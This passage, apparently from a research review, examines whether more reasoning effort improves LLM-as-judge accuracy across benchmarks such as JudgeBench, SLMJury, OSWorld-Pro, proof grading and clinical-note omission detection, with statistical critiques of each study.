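The three GPT-5.6 models responded differently to increases in reasoning effort. Sol, the largest, improved at each level up to extra high but did not improve further at maximum effort, although it wrote 70% more tokens. Terra, the middle model, scored 77.2 with no reasoning and 77.1 at high effort, then gained 3.8 points over the last two levels. An experiment with Terra that stopped at high effort would have found no benefit from reasoning. Luna, the smallest, gained little until medium effort and was still improving at the maximum.

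People scored 95.4 on the same measure, so all three judges had room to improve. The judges fell short mostly in deciding whether a subgoal was feasible and whether a step made progress, the two labels that human annotators also agreed on least.

Sol's average score levels off partly because changes in its component scores cancel out. Between extra-high and maximum effort, its score for recognizing progress rose from 71.6 to 74.7, while its score for feasibility, which generally falls with effort, dropped from 65.3 to 61.9. Its other two scores barely moved, so the average did not change. The progress score only counts steps on which the judge got feasibility right, so part of its rise may come from a change in which steps count, but the extra 5,000 tokens clearly changed Sol's verdicts.

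GPT-OSS-120B's 12-point gain on proofs is also substantial, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 20 points even if the two runs are treated as separate samples. But the gain is still compatible with judging levelling off early. Most candidate proofs fail, and based on the pass counts for the benchmark's other parts, a judge that failed every proof would have scored 68.5% on this sample. GPT-OSS-120B did only slightly better than that at minimal effort. There are no results for effort levels between those of the two runs, so it may have got most of its 12 points from the first few hundred tokens.

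### Whether the sample could have shown a gain

A flat line from a small sample rules out large gains only. If a larger budget corrects $b$ of $n$ verdicts and makes $c$ others wrong, the paired 95% interval for the change in accuracy is approximately

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

For Gemini's 200 proofs, ten decisions changed between the default and high settings. Five became right and five became wrong, so overall accuracy did not change. The confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 3.1.

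Gemini made only 32 errors, so a three-point gain would remove about six of them, or 19%. o3-mini removed about the same share of its errors on JudgeBench at each step up in effort, which is the main evidence for the opposite view. The flat result on proofs therefore can't quite rule out an equally large return. The true interval is probably even wider, because the 200 proofs come from only 30 problems and a judge that misreads a problem may misgrade several proofs of it. If verdicts kept changing at the same rate, it would take about 1,900 independent proofs to measure the effect to within one percentage point either way.

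The other samples have a similar problem. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Gemini's fall of 0.75 points from low to high effort amounts to three labels out of 402. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's gain of 1.3 points between the same settings is about five labels. Gemini's line looks flat and DeepSeek's looks as if it's rising, but without the individual verdicts it's impossible to distinguish either change from zero, or the two changes from each other. Running each judge three times reduces the noise in its verdicts but doesn't add any reports to the sample.

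Islam and Song's 630 pairs support an early gain more clearly than the levelling off after it. The gain from minimal to low effort is 7.5 points, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 13 points even if the two effort levels are treated as independent samples. The change from low to high effort is three pairs, and an interval calculated the same way extends more than 5 points either side of it.

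### Whether there was room to improve

A judge's score can also level off because the test cannot measure further improvement. This is the main weakness of the 96.5% result. For 553 of the 600 answers, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the label from the judges, using the majority verdict wherever at least 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed. All 60 agreed on 429 answers. Every judge is scored as correct on those answers at every setting, even if all the judges were wrong, so those answers cannot show a difference between effort levels.

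Results on the remaining answers were less uniform. On the 124 with near-unanimous verdicts, the judges made 144 errors at low effort and 119 at the default, or 17% fewer, though an error here means disagreeing with the other judges. On the 47 ambiguous answers, which the researchers labelled by hand, extra effort did not help: accuracy was 64.5% at low effort and 64.2% at the default. This group is the most informative because the judges got more than a third of it wrong, but it is also small and, by construction, the most contentious.

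Disputed labels also limit how well a judge can score in the other studies. Wang and colleagues' experts initially disagreed on 65 of the 402 requirements, or 16%, and settled them by discussion. Gemini's verdicts differed from the final labels about as often, and at least some of its errors were probably on the same requirements. There is even less room for improvement on one set of long answers to questions from a Reddit forum. Rao and Callison-Burch found that a single rater matched the rounded average of the other raters 55% of the time, while the three language models matched the final label 65% to 72% of the time. More thinking can hardly bring a judge closer to human opinion when it already agrees with the consensus more often than a typical person does.

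The output scale causes some of the disagreement on proofs. The judges could only answer 0, 1, 6 or 7, while human graders also gave scores in between. Across the full benchmark, three cheaper judges all passed 45 proofs that the human grader had failed, and the human had given 32 of those a 4 or 5. A judge that sees such a proof as mostly right has to round it down to a clear fail or up to a pass. GPT-5.5 regraded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing any scores and agreed with the judges on 18.

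But this can't fully explain why Gemini stopped at 84%. A rule that passed a proof only when all three cheaper models passed it averaged 90.2% agreement on the same 200 proofs over four runs. Gemini's score could therefore have been at least six points higher under the same labels and output scale, but it did not rise that far with 8,000 extra tokens per proof. Because Gemini used more tokens and its score had room to rise, this is the best evidence of saturation among these results, though it still allows for a gain of about three points.

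A judge may also lack the evidence it needs. For example, it cannot work out the color of a coat from frames that don't show it. Islam and Song inspected 100 pairs that the four strongest video judges had got wrong. In about 61, the search system never found the relevant clip, and in another 15 it found the clip but sampled the wrong frames. Only about 16 were failures of reasoning.

That explanation fits Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite less well, since the model was not among those four. When Islam and Song limited the search to the two video segments that contained the evidence, its accuracy rose from 59.5% to 63.9%. This gain was much larger than the one from extra thinking beyond the low setting, but it left the model far below the 93.0% that people reached. Flash-Lite also reversed its verdict on about half of the pairs when the two answers changed places. It seems to have plateaued because it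 was too weak for the task, not because it had already extracted everything useful from the answers.

### Whether the judge really thought longer

Islam and Song write that Flash-Lite's output more than quintupled between low and high effort, but their token counts show that increase between minimal and high effort. From low to high, output less than doubled, from 1,035 to 1,948 tokens. The flat part of the curve therefore covers a narrow range of output lengths and ends at a length where Terra, on a very different task, had not yet begun to improve.

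The same doubt applies to comparisons of low and default effort. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, Kimi K3 made 46 errors at each setting, with the same number in every group of answers. That might mean that it gained nothing from extra reasoning, or that the two settings produced nearly the same reasoning. From low to default effort, GPT-5.6 Terra's errors fell from 88 to 70, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 59 to 70. An average over ten models can stay flat while some of them improve and others get worse.

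Levelling off also matters less financially when input makes up most of the cost, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Going from low to high effort raised the cost of Flash-Lite's run by only 8%. But for Gemini's proofs, reasoning made up most of the cost, so the high setting was an expensive way to get the same agreement.

### Solvers level off too

Solvers also plateau, as *s1* showed by forcing a model to keep thinking. So even a well-established plateau in judging would not show that judges benefit less from longer thinking than solvers do.

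Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, report that a solver stopped improving much earlier. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 model, and cut off its thinking at budgets from 256 to 4,096 tokens. They also ran it with no set budget, up to a ceiling of 10,000 tokens. On 200 grade-school problems from GSM8K and 200 competition problems from MATH-500, accuracy was essentially flat from 256 tokens upward. With no set budget, the model scored 74.0% on GSM8K and 62.5% on MATH-500, so it still had room to improve on both.

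These results need the same scrutiny as the judging results. Oladri and colleagues define the sufficient budget as the smallest budget at and above which the model keeps at least 95% of its uncapped accuracy. For GSM8K, the 95% interval for that budget is 256 to 512 tokens. For MATH-500, it is 256 to 4,096 tokens, the entire range they tested, so the data barely narrow down where accuracy levels off. The cap also applies only to the thinking phase, so a model cut off after 256 tokens could keep working through the problem in its visible answer. That would make its accuracy look less dependent on thinking than it is.

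The same model behaved differently on 200 problems from past AIME competitions. With no set budget, it finished its reasoning on 113 of them, after about 4,100 tokens on average, and got 96.5% of those right. On the other 87, it was still reasoning at 10,000 tokens and got 11.5% right. Oladri and colleagues found no budget at which accuracy on these problems settled. This may be partly because they always had the model choose its most likely next token, which DeepSeek advises against because it can cause repetition.

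So the same solver can appear to need 256 tokens on one set of problems and several thousand on another. If a judge has to do similar work, its performance should also level off later on harder problems, and a plateau on easy problems would predict little about hard ones.

o3-mini allows a rough comparison of how fast judging and solving flatten in one model. As a solver on GPQA, it removed 23% of its errors going from low to medium effort but only 9% of the remainder going from medium to high. Its errors as a judge on JudgeBench fell by about a fifth at both steps. If anything, its solving levelled off sooner, though the questions were different and the uncertainty at each step is large. A matched test of Gemini's flat line on proofs would have Gemini write its own proofs for those 30 Olympiad problems at both settings, to see whether it goes on improving as a solver where it stopped improving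 as a judge.

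## The view that the return depends on how much solving a judgment requires

Some judges keep improving with longer thinking and others level off early, perhaps because they are doing different kinds of work. If so, the return to thinking varies with the task. Extra tokens help when the verdict depends on steps the model can carry out, such as redoing a calculation or tracing what a program does. They help little when it depends on a fact the model doesn't know, on taste, or on a difference that is obvious from reading the two answers.

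A small extension of the guessing model makes the claim precise. Suppose a share $w$ of the pairs in a test needs worked steps. The judge completes those steps correctly with probability $r$ and guesses when it fails. If a larger budget raises $r$ and changes nothing on the other pairs, then

$$\Delta\text{accuracy} = w\,(1-\text{chance})\,(r_{\text{large}} - r_{\text{small}})$$

With two answers to choose from, raising $r$ from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 12 points on a test where 60% of the pairs require solving, but only 2 points where 10% do. A benchmark's average return therefore depends heavily on its mix of questions. o3-mini gained far more on JudgeBench's reasoning puzzles than on its knowledge pairs, so a different share of puzzles would have changed its overall gain.

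This view makes two predictions that could prove wrong. Giving the judge a correct answer should reduce how much it gains from longer thinking, because that removes much of the work. A judge should also gain from longer thinking wherever the verdict requires steps it can carry out.

### Gains by subject

*Reasoning Is Not Free* makes the broadest comparison across subjects, testing Qwen3 judges with thinking on and off. On JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, the largest gains relative to the tokens used were in mathematics and coding. In safety and knowledge, thinking helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. The paper's JudgeBench set has 620 pairs, as many as the GPT-4o and Claude sets combined, and the paper uses RewardBench 2 as a series of two-way choices.

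There is more evidence for some subjects than for others. JudgeBench has only 73 coding pairs and 90 mathematics pairs, so the result for those subjects depends mostly on RewardBench, which has 984 and 447. RewardBench has 740 safety pairs and RewardBench 2 has 450 safety items, enough to make a large undetected gain on safety unlikely.

Over the paper's evaluation data as a whole, the judges improved as follows.

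| Judge | Accuracy, thinking off → on | Errors removed | Tokens, relative to thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% → 78.4% | 28% | about 19× |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% → 86.5% | 25% | about 6× |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% → 87.9% | 32% | about 6× |

The smallest judge gained the most points, but thinking removed between a quarter and a third of the errors at every size. The prompt asks for a short explanation before the verdict even with thinking off, so the baseline includes some reasoning. A Llama pair showed a larger gain, from 67.3% to 79.9%, but the thinking judge was a separate model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, so the gain combines the effects of thinking and training.

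The number of tokens that thinking adds also varies with the material. With thinking on, the 4B judge used 3.4 times as many tokens as with it off on WildGuardMix, a collection of safety examples, and 11.2 times as many on Magpie Ultra, a general collection of instructions. This is consistent with the idea that safety judgments require less working out. But if thinking also adds relatively few tokens on the benchmarks' safety items, the weak gain in safety may partly reflect the smaller amount of thinking.

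The paper also compares individual verdicts and finds three patterns, with an example of each:

- Thinking helps when the judge has to verify something. One JudgeBench problem turns on how many times 7 divides 50 factorial. With thinking off, the judge preferred the more detailed solution even though it had miscounted the contribution of 49. With thinking on, it did the count itself, got 7 + 1 = 8, and found the mistake.
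- Thinking is redundant when the difference is plain. Asked why Mars looks red, one answer names iron oxide and the other copper oxide. The judge picked iron oxide in both modes.
- Thinking can hurt when it brings in irrelevant considerations. On a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the thinking judge faulted the better answer over side issues such as the choice of tuning fork, and changed a right verdict to a wrong one.

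In the medical example, the thinking judge may just not have known the answer, since it also decided that the correct option was (I), while the better answer had chosen (D). With thinking off, it reached the right verdict partly because the better answer was more detailed and committed to one option, which looks more like luck than judgment. Three chosen examples can't show how often each pattern occurs.

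The researchers trained RACER, a small network, to decide from the question and the two answers when thinking is worth the extra tokens. On data like its training data, RACER matched the accuracy of thinking on every item with about half the tokens, so the return on thinking seems partly predictable from the item. When the researchers asked the 4B judge itself whether it needed to think, it answered yes for 99.5% of items.

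### Solving and judging on JudgeBench

JudgeBench's premise is that a model which struggles to solve a question will also struggle to judge answers to it. Tan and colleagues tested four models on both solving and judging, and the premise fits the models' overall scores much better than their scores in each subject.

| Solver → judge (%) | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
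| GPT-4o | 48.7 → 50.7 | 53.1 → 54.1 | 58.9 → 75.0 | 73.8 → 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 → 62.3 | 62.2 → 66.3 | 60.7 → 66.1 | 88.1 → 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 → 55.8 | 63.3 → 54.1 | 67.9 → 69.6 | 66.7 → 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 → 49.4 | 42.9 → 42.9 | 37.5 → 64.3 | 64.3 → 26.2 |

(Tan and colleagues list Llama's solving scores for reasoning and mathematics the other way round. But 67.9% is 38 out of 56 and 63.3% is 62 out of 98, and there are 56 mathematics questions and 98 reasoning questions, so the two figures must have been swapped.)

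On average, the four models solved 73% of the coding questions, their highest score in any subject, but judged 50% of the coding pairs correctly, their lowest. In mathematics, they solved 56% of the questions and judged 69% of the pairs correctly. Tan and colleagues suggest that coding answers are harder to evaluate and that logical errors in mathematics are easier to spot.

I'd expect the form of the answers to matter too.

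A judge that solves a problem and gets 42 can pick the solution that ends in 42. Two programs have no final answer to compare, and writing a third program that works doesn't show which of the two fails. To find that out, the judge has to trace each program on test inputs, which is separate work from solving the problem. That would explain why more thinking helped o3-mini so much on the coding pairs. On this view, the return on longer thinking depends on how much work the verdict takes, which can be more or less than the original question takes.

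Reward models, which write no reasoning, offer some support for this view. The five that Tan and colleagues tested scored 59% to 64% overall, and the best of them matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In mathematics they scored 64% to 84%. In coding, four of the five scored exactly 50%, which is chance for a model that scores each answer separately, and the fifth scored 55%. The coding figures are rough because there were only 42 pairs, but the results suggest that a model can pick up signs of bad mathematics without working through it and can't do the same for a faulty program.

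#### What the selection rule builds in

JudgeBench's rule of keeping only the questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently also affects this comparison. If the model solves a question with probability $p$ and answers it $k$ times, the chance that the question survives is

$$P(\text{kept}) = 1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

With eight answers, for example, a question that the model solves half the time has a 99% chance of being kept, while one that it solves 99% of the time has only an 8% chance. The rule therefore pulls GPT-4o's solving score toward the middle. Because that score partly reflects how Tan and colleagues chose the questions, its near match with GPT-4o's judging score is weak evidence for the premise. The rule doesn't constrain the other three models' scores in the same way, although they probably find many of the same questions hard.

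The second set of pairs, built from questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered inconsistently, is a better test. Claude's judging score was 19.5 points lower on that set than on the GPT-4o pairs, while GPT-4o's was only 2.7 points lower, at 53.9%. Both models faced the same change in subjects and general difficulty, so most of Claude's drop seems to come from judging questions that it answers inconsistently. Claude also wrote the wrong answers in that set, and a model may be especially likely to accept its own mistakes.

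### Supplying the answer

If thinking helps a judge mainly by letting it solve the problem, a judge that already has the solution should gain less from thinking. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this with 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered them at low, medium and high effort. The same six combinations of model and effort level then graded all the answers, using a rubric that included the official answer and marking criteria where the examiners had published them.

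More effort raised Luna's own answers from 79.0% to 93.4% of full marks, though Sonnet's did not improve. When the models graded, more effort changed the average mark they gave by at most 0.6 percentage points. Lin concludes that a judge with a good rubric needs very little intelligence.

But these two figures measure different things. A higher mark for an answer means a better answer, while a judge's average mark shows only how lenient it is. That average could stay the same even if the judge corrected many marks, some upward and some downward. The distance between each judge's marks and the consensus of the other judges is more informative. From low to high effort, it rose from 3.2 to 3.5 percentage points for Luna and fell from 3.0 to 2.3 for Sonnet. Judges based on the larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were no closer to the consensus.

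No human graded the answers, so the consensus could be wrong. To limit that risk, Lin included a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers as controls. The judges gave the blank sheet zero every time and the official answers 99% of full marks on average. Higher effort did make the judges more consistent. When Luna regraded the same answer, the standard deviation of its marks was 8.0 points at low effort and 3.8 at high effort.

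Lin then removed parts of the rubric on 12 of the questions and had the same judges regrade the same answers. He measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in marks that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges. The correlation was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer alone. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628, the marks rose by 7.4 points, and the judges' effort mattered again.

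This is close to what the view predicts. The questions, answers and judges stayed the same, so the official answer probably caused the change. But twelve questions is a small sample, and judges can agree with one another and still be wrong.

The marks may also have risen because the judges could no longer tell which answers were right. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

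#### References in proof grading

Research on mathematical proofs also supports this view, though less directly. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested judges that graded competition proofs without a reference solution, and found that cheaper models were up to about 10% less accurate than frontier models. That gap disappeared in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, which gave the judges a reference solution. The second paper suggests that a reference leaves the judge with less to work out for itself. But the two papers tested different judges and proofs, so the reference may not be the only reason the gap disappeared.

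A reference solution doesn't remove all of the judge's work either. GPT-OSS-120B had one for every proof and still gained 12 points from more reasoning effort. A correct proof can take a completely different route from the reference, leaving the judge to check the steps with little help. The 4B judge tested by Jayarao and colleagues gained less from a reference solution than from thinking.

How the judge uses the reference also matters. *Rethinking LLM Judges* compares ways of prompting five models to grade mathematics, measuring each by its correlation with human grades. A single prompt that told the judge to compare the student's solution with the reference was the best method for three models and among the top three for the other two. More elaborate pipelines, including one in which judges debate, did consistently worse than simpler methods.

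References also introduce errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* finds that judges relying only on references give low scores to correct answers that the references leave out. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports anchoring on the reference material as the clearest failure among those tested directly. More thinking might correct such an error, but only if the judge works on the problem independently, which the reference was supposed to make unnecessary.

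### Omissions in clinical notes

A harder case for this view comes from medicine, where software now drafts clinical notes from recordings of consultations. Three published audits found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in such notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models detect these omissions.

The test set contains 500 pairs, each with a complete note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs the copy leaves out a fact that the transcript establishes, and in the other 202 it adds or alters one. A judge succeeds on a pair if it scores the flawed copy below the complete note, and a coin flip would score 0.5. The eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

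The fact missing from the note was in the transcript, so the judges had the information they needed. The steps are also simple, since a judge can list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. If longer thinking helped whenever a verdict needs steps the model can carry out, it should help here.

More reasoning did not help in the one small comparison of effort, which used 38 pairs. The score was 0.828 without reasoning and 0.813 at medium effort, but with so few pairs, the true effect could still be a sizeable gain or loss. Both scores are also well above what the eight designs scored on omissions, so the comparison doesn't settle whether more reasoning would help judges catch the omissions they usually miss.

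The evidence on prompting is much stronger. Rewording the instructions, combining several votes and optimizing the prompt automatically mostly changed how readily the judge flagged a note, without making it much better at telling flawed notes from complete ones. Fox and colleagues argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to check, because an omission leaves no text to point at. The judges improved when they had to list the facts and then check each one against the note. The list accounted for about a third of the improvement, and the separate verdicts on each fact accounted for the rest.

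The return to thinking may therefore depend on whether the judge does the work a verdict needs, as well as on whether it can. The research on grading proofs without a reference also found that smaller models had the mathematical ability to check proofs, but general judging prompts didn't bring it out reliably. One of the more specific prompts in that paper includes instructions to read from the beginning, verify each step and stop at the first error. If longer thinking doesn't improve a judge under a general prompt, the judge may have used the extra tokens on work the verdict didn't need.

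Even with a better procedure, the judges missed most omissions. Fox and colleagues' pipeline, which checks each fact separately, flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Giving the judge the same procedure in a single prompt caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, at about a tenth of the cost per note. Both methods failed when a fact missing from one section appeared under another heading. In a separate study, physicians reviewing notes caught omissions about as often as objective errors, so the weakness seems to come from the models rather than the task.

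## When longer deliberation makes verdicts worse

Some judges get clearly worse when they reason for longer. In the results so far, longer thinking has either helped judges or made little difference, apart from scattered losses such as those on some safety and knowledge questions. *SLMJury* has the most evidence of clear losses. It tests 16 small open models as judges and compares verdicts of at most 10 tokens with verdicts of up to 8,192.

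### Ten tokens against 8,192

The judges have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and come from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families. Each judge is given a question, the reference answer and a candidate's solution, and decides whether the candidate's final answer is correct. Three of the eight benchmarks are mathematical: GSM8K, MATH and GSM-Plus, which alters GSM8K's problems, for example by changing the numbers. Two contain science questions. The other three test general reasoning. HellaSwag's questions are about how a passage continues, WinoGrande's are about what a pronoun refers to, and TruthfulQA's are ones that people often answer falsely. Two models each answered all 32,412 questions, giving 64,824 judgments per setting. A program labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference.

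Three of the judges always think, so they ran only at the longer limit, leaving 13 to compare. Eight of the 13 were more accurate on mathematics with short verdicts, and eight were more accurate on general reasoning with long ones. Some differences were large. With the longer limit, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM-Plus fell from 96.01% to 85.50%, more than tripling its error rate, while Qwen3-4B's accuracy on WinoGrande rose from 71.43% to 94.55%, removing four fifths of its errors.

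The table gives each judge's average over the three benchmarks in each area, from the lowest to the highest short-verdict score in mathematics.

| Judge | Mathematics, 10 → 8,192 tokens | General reasoning, 10 → 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0 → 67.0 | 47.2 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.6 → 86.7 | 62.6 → 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.3 → 89.2 | 62.1 → 68.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.6 → 88.3 | 79.6 → 77.7 |
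| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.3 → 91.9 | 80.9 → 83.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 → 92.0 | 83.4 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.5 → 86.0 | 58.6 → 66.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 95.6 → 95.1 | 83.4 → 82.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6 → 93.6 | 86.4 → 86.4 |
| Phi-4 | 95.9 → 93.3 | 86.5 → 85.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.9 → 94.4 | 58.7 → 80.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.4 → 93.8 | 85.8 → 86.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.6 → 94.1 | 74.8 → 86.5 |

*SLMJury* concludes that the type of task, rather than the judge's ability, determines whether longer reasoning helps, but the averages support this only in part. Only four judges (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B) did better with short verdicts on mathematics and long verdicts on general reasoning. Ability seems to matter a great deal in mathematics. All five judges that scored below 90% with short verdicts improved with longer ones, and all eight that scored above 94% got worse.

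The paper attributes the gain on WinoGrande to the several steps needed to work out what a pronoun refers to. But Qwen3-8B scored 93.8% there in ten tokens, and the judges were also given the right answer. A judge that accepted every answer would have scored about 73%, slightly more than Qwen3-4B did with short verdicts. In those verdicts, the model seems to have failed at something more basic than reasoning, perhaps the format. WinoGrande numbers its two options, and the labelling program converts the numbers to letters. If the judges saw the original numbers, they had to work out that "2" and "B" were the same answer.

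The labels may also hide some of the effect of longer reasoning. On HellaSwag, six judges scored between 79.2% and 79.7% with long verdicts, although they only had to compare an answer with the reference. Scores this close suggest that many of the labels are wrong, in which case more thinking could not have raised the scores much further.

### Whether the candidate's reasoning misleads the judge

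*SLMJury* proposes an explanation for the losses in mathematics, based mainly on Qwen2.5-3B. With the longer limit, this judge's errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. According to the paper, the judge follows the candidate's plausible steps and then accepts the wrong conclusion. A ten-token verdict is too short for the judge to work through those steps.

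The judges had ways to avoid this mistake. On the mathematics problems, they saw the reference answer, with a worked solution where the benchmark provided one. Both prompts also told them to look only at the final answer, though the paper's main text mentions this instruction only for the short prompt. A judge would have to disregard the instruction and overlook a visible mismatch between two answers to be misled. A model with 3 billion parameters may well do that, but the paper doesn't count how often it happened.

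If judges lose accuracy because they are talked into accepting wrong answers, they should lose more where more of the candidates' answers were wrong, which gives a rough test of the explanation. About 11% were wrong on GSM8K, 30% on GSM-Plus and 37% on MATH. Qwen2.5-3B lost 3.2, 10.5 and 11.8 points respectively, about a third of the wrong answers each time, as the explanation predicts. But Phi-4 and the three largest Qwen3 judges lost 4.4 to 6.7 points on GSM-Plus and at most 1.1 on MATH, which doesn't fit. Something specific to GSM-Plus may have caused their losses, such as reference answers that a judge disagrees with after working through the altered problem.

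The prompt also changed with the token limit, and the long version asked for an explanation and a verdict in a different format. For the Qwen3 judges, the thinking mode and sampling changed too. Qwen2.5-3B's decline is the most convincing because the model used deterministic sampling at both limits and gave a readable verdict more than 99.7% of the time.

There is better evidence that a candidate's reasoning can mislead a weak judge. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) showed judges either an answer alone or the answer with the reasoning behind it. On one set of factual questions, Qwen3-8B accepted about half of the wrong answers when it saw them alone and 86% when it also saw the reasoning. With the reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer wrong answers (8%, down from 29%) but rejected more right ones (44%, up from 9%). The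 experiment did not vary how long the judges thought, and they had no reference answer to check against.

Longer reasoning can also give an unhelpful instruction more influence. *SLMJury* told some judges to act as a highly critical academic reviewer. This lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 1.4 points with short verdicts and 11.9 points with long ones, because it began to reject correct answers. But the effect wasn't general. Across six such personas, longer reasoning made Phi-4-mini, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B less stable and made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B more stable.

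Debate between judges is another way to extend deliberation, and it did not help either. *SLMJury* had three judges give verdicts and then criticize one another's reasoning for up to five rounds. When three copies of Qwen3-4B debated and disagreed at the start, a copy with the right verdict gave it up in 35% to 40% of cases. The debate scored 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for Qwen3-4B alone.

Two other studies found gains where *SLMJury* might suggest losses. Jayarao and colleagues found that thinking helped a Qwen3-4B judge most on mathematics and code, where it chose between two answers without a reference. When a capable judge has a reference, it may have so little to work out that longer reasoning mostly adds chances to go wrong. Fox and colleagues changed only the reasoning setting and the token cap. On 151 pairs of clinical notes, their judge's score for detecting omissions rose from 0.570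 with no reasoning to 0.670 at high effort. Their smaller comparison, of 38 pairs, found no gain.

### Judging whether a subgoal is feasible

*OSWorld-Pro* includes a label for whether the agent's current subgoal is feasible. A subgoal that requires a nonexistent menu option, for example, is not. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.5 on these judgments with no reasoning and 61.9 at maximum effort. GPT-5.6 Terra's score peaked at 67.4 at medium effort and fell to 62.0 at maximum. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 58.9 both with no reasoning and at maximum effort.

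The researchers attribute the decline to optimism. Human annotators marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible. Sol marked 9.7% with no reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort, possibly because longer reasoning turns up more ways the subgoal might still be achieved. The researchers note that a subgoal can look infeasible until the agent opens the right menu, so the judgment is partly subjective.

The scoring rule magnifies the effect of this shift. It averages one score for the feasible cases with another for the infeasible ones, so the rare infeasible cases count for half. A judge that called every subgoal feasible would agree with the annotators about 85% of the time but score only about 46. Sol may therefore be as good as before at identifying the more doubtful subgoals, but require more evidence to call one infeasible. If so, asking it to be more skeptical might recover some of the loss.

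A judge's accuracy can rise, fall and then recover as its thinking budget grows. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict how confident climate experts were in statements from reports by the UN's climate panel. Its accuracy rose from 41.7% without thinking to 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, then dropped to 35.7% at 768. At the maximum budget of 24,576 tokens, it returned to 41.7%. Comparing only the 768-token budget with no thinking would have made the harm look lasting.

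### Solvers get worse too

Longer thinking can also make problem solving worse. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested three small reasoning models on mathematics. In one series, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average thinking increased from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% as it reached 15,980 tokens.

Several things can cause a falling curve like this, and some don't involve a model reasoning its way from a right answer to a wrong one.

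| Cause | What happens | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers change for the worse | The model reaches a right answer and abandons it | Follow the same items across budgets and count changes in both directions |
| Unfinished reasoning | The model reaches the token limit before it answers | Count missing and cut-off answers separately |
| Forced continuation | The experimenter stops the model from finishing | Compare with runs that the model ends itself |
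| Harder items draw longer reasoning | Easy items finish early and leave the hard ones | Compare accuracy on the same items at every budget |

#### Forced continuation

Ghosal and colleagues extended the reasoning by adding "Wait" when the model had finished, as in *s1*. The fall from 87.3% therefore shows the effect of forcing a model to continue, and is weak evidence about models that choose to think for longer.

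They suggest that extra thinking makes the model's answers more varied. In their simplified version, answers lie on a line and follow a bell curve. The reward also follows a bell curve, centered on the best answer. Let $d$ be the distance between the centers of the two curves and $v$ the sum of their variances. The expected reward is then

$$\frac{e^{-d^2/(2v)}}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}$$

If the typical answer is far from the best one, more variety at first produces more answers near the best. More variety raises $v$, and the expected reward peaks when $v = d^2$. Beyond that, the expected reward falls because the answers are too spread out. Ghosal and colleagues also found that one model's answers became more varied as they added "Wait". But the variety could be a result of the model's reasoning going wrong rather than the cause. The simplified version also gives partial credit for near misses, while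 a mathematics answer is either right or wrong.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) forced models to use between 500 and 16,000 tokens. From about 7,000 tokens, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and this point came earlier on easier problems. This would be expected if the model had already finished the easy problems and "Wait" kept prompting it to look for a mistake. Judges in *SLMJury* and *OSWorld-Pro* could stop when they chose, so forced continuation can't explain their losses.

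#### Unfinished reasoning

A token limit can make a model that thinks at length look worse than it is. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), reasoning models wrote about 6,780 tokens on average, and accuracy fell from 72% to 44% under a limit of 1,024. If an experiment raises a judge's effort but not its token limit, some of the longer runs may reach the limit before giving a verdict, which would lower accuracy. The limit didn't cause the decline of Qwen2.5-3B, which almost always gave a verdict.

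#### Harder items draw longer reasoning

Researchers often plot accuracy only for the chains of reasoning that are still running at each length. Suppose three of four chains hold the right answer, and two of those three finish. Only one of the remaining two is right, so accuracy among running chains falls from 75% to 50% without any answer changing.

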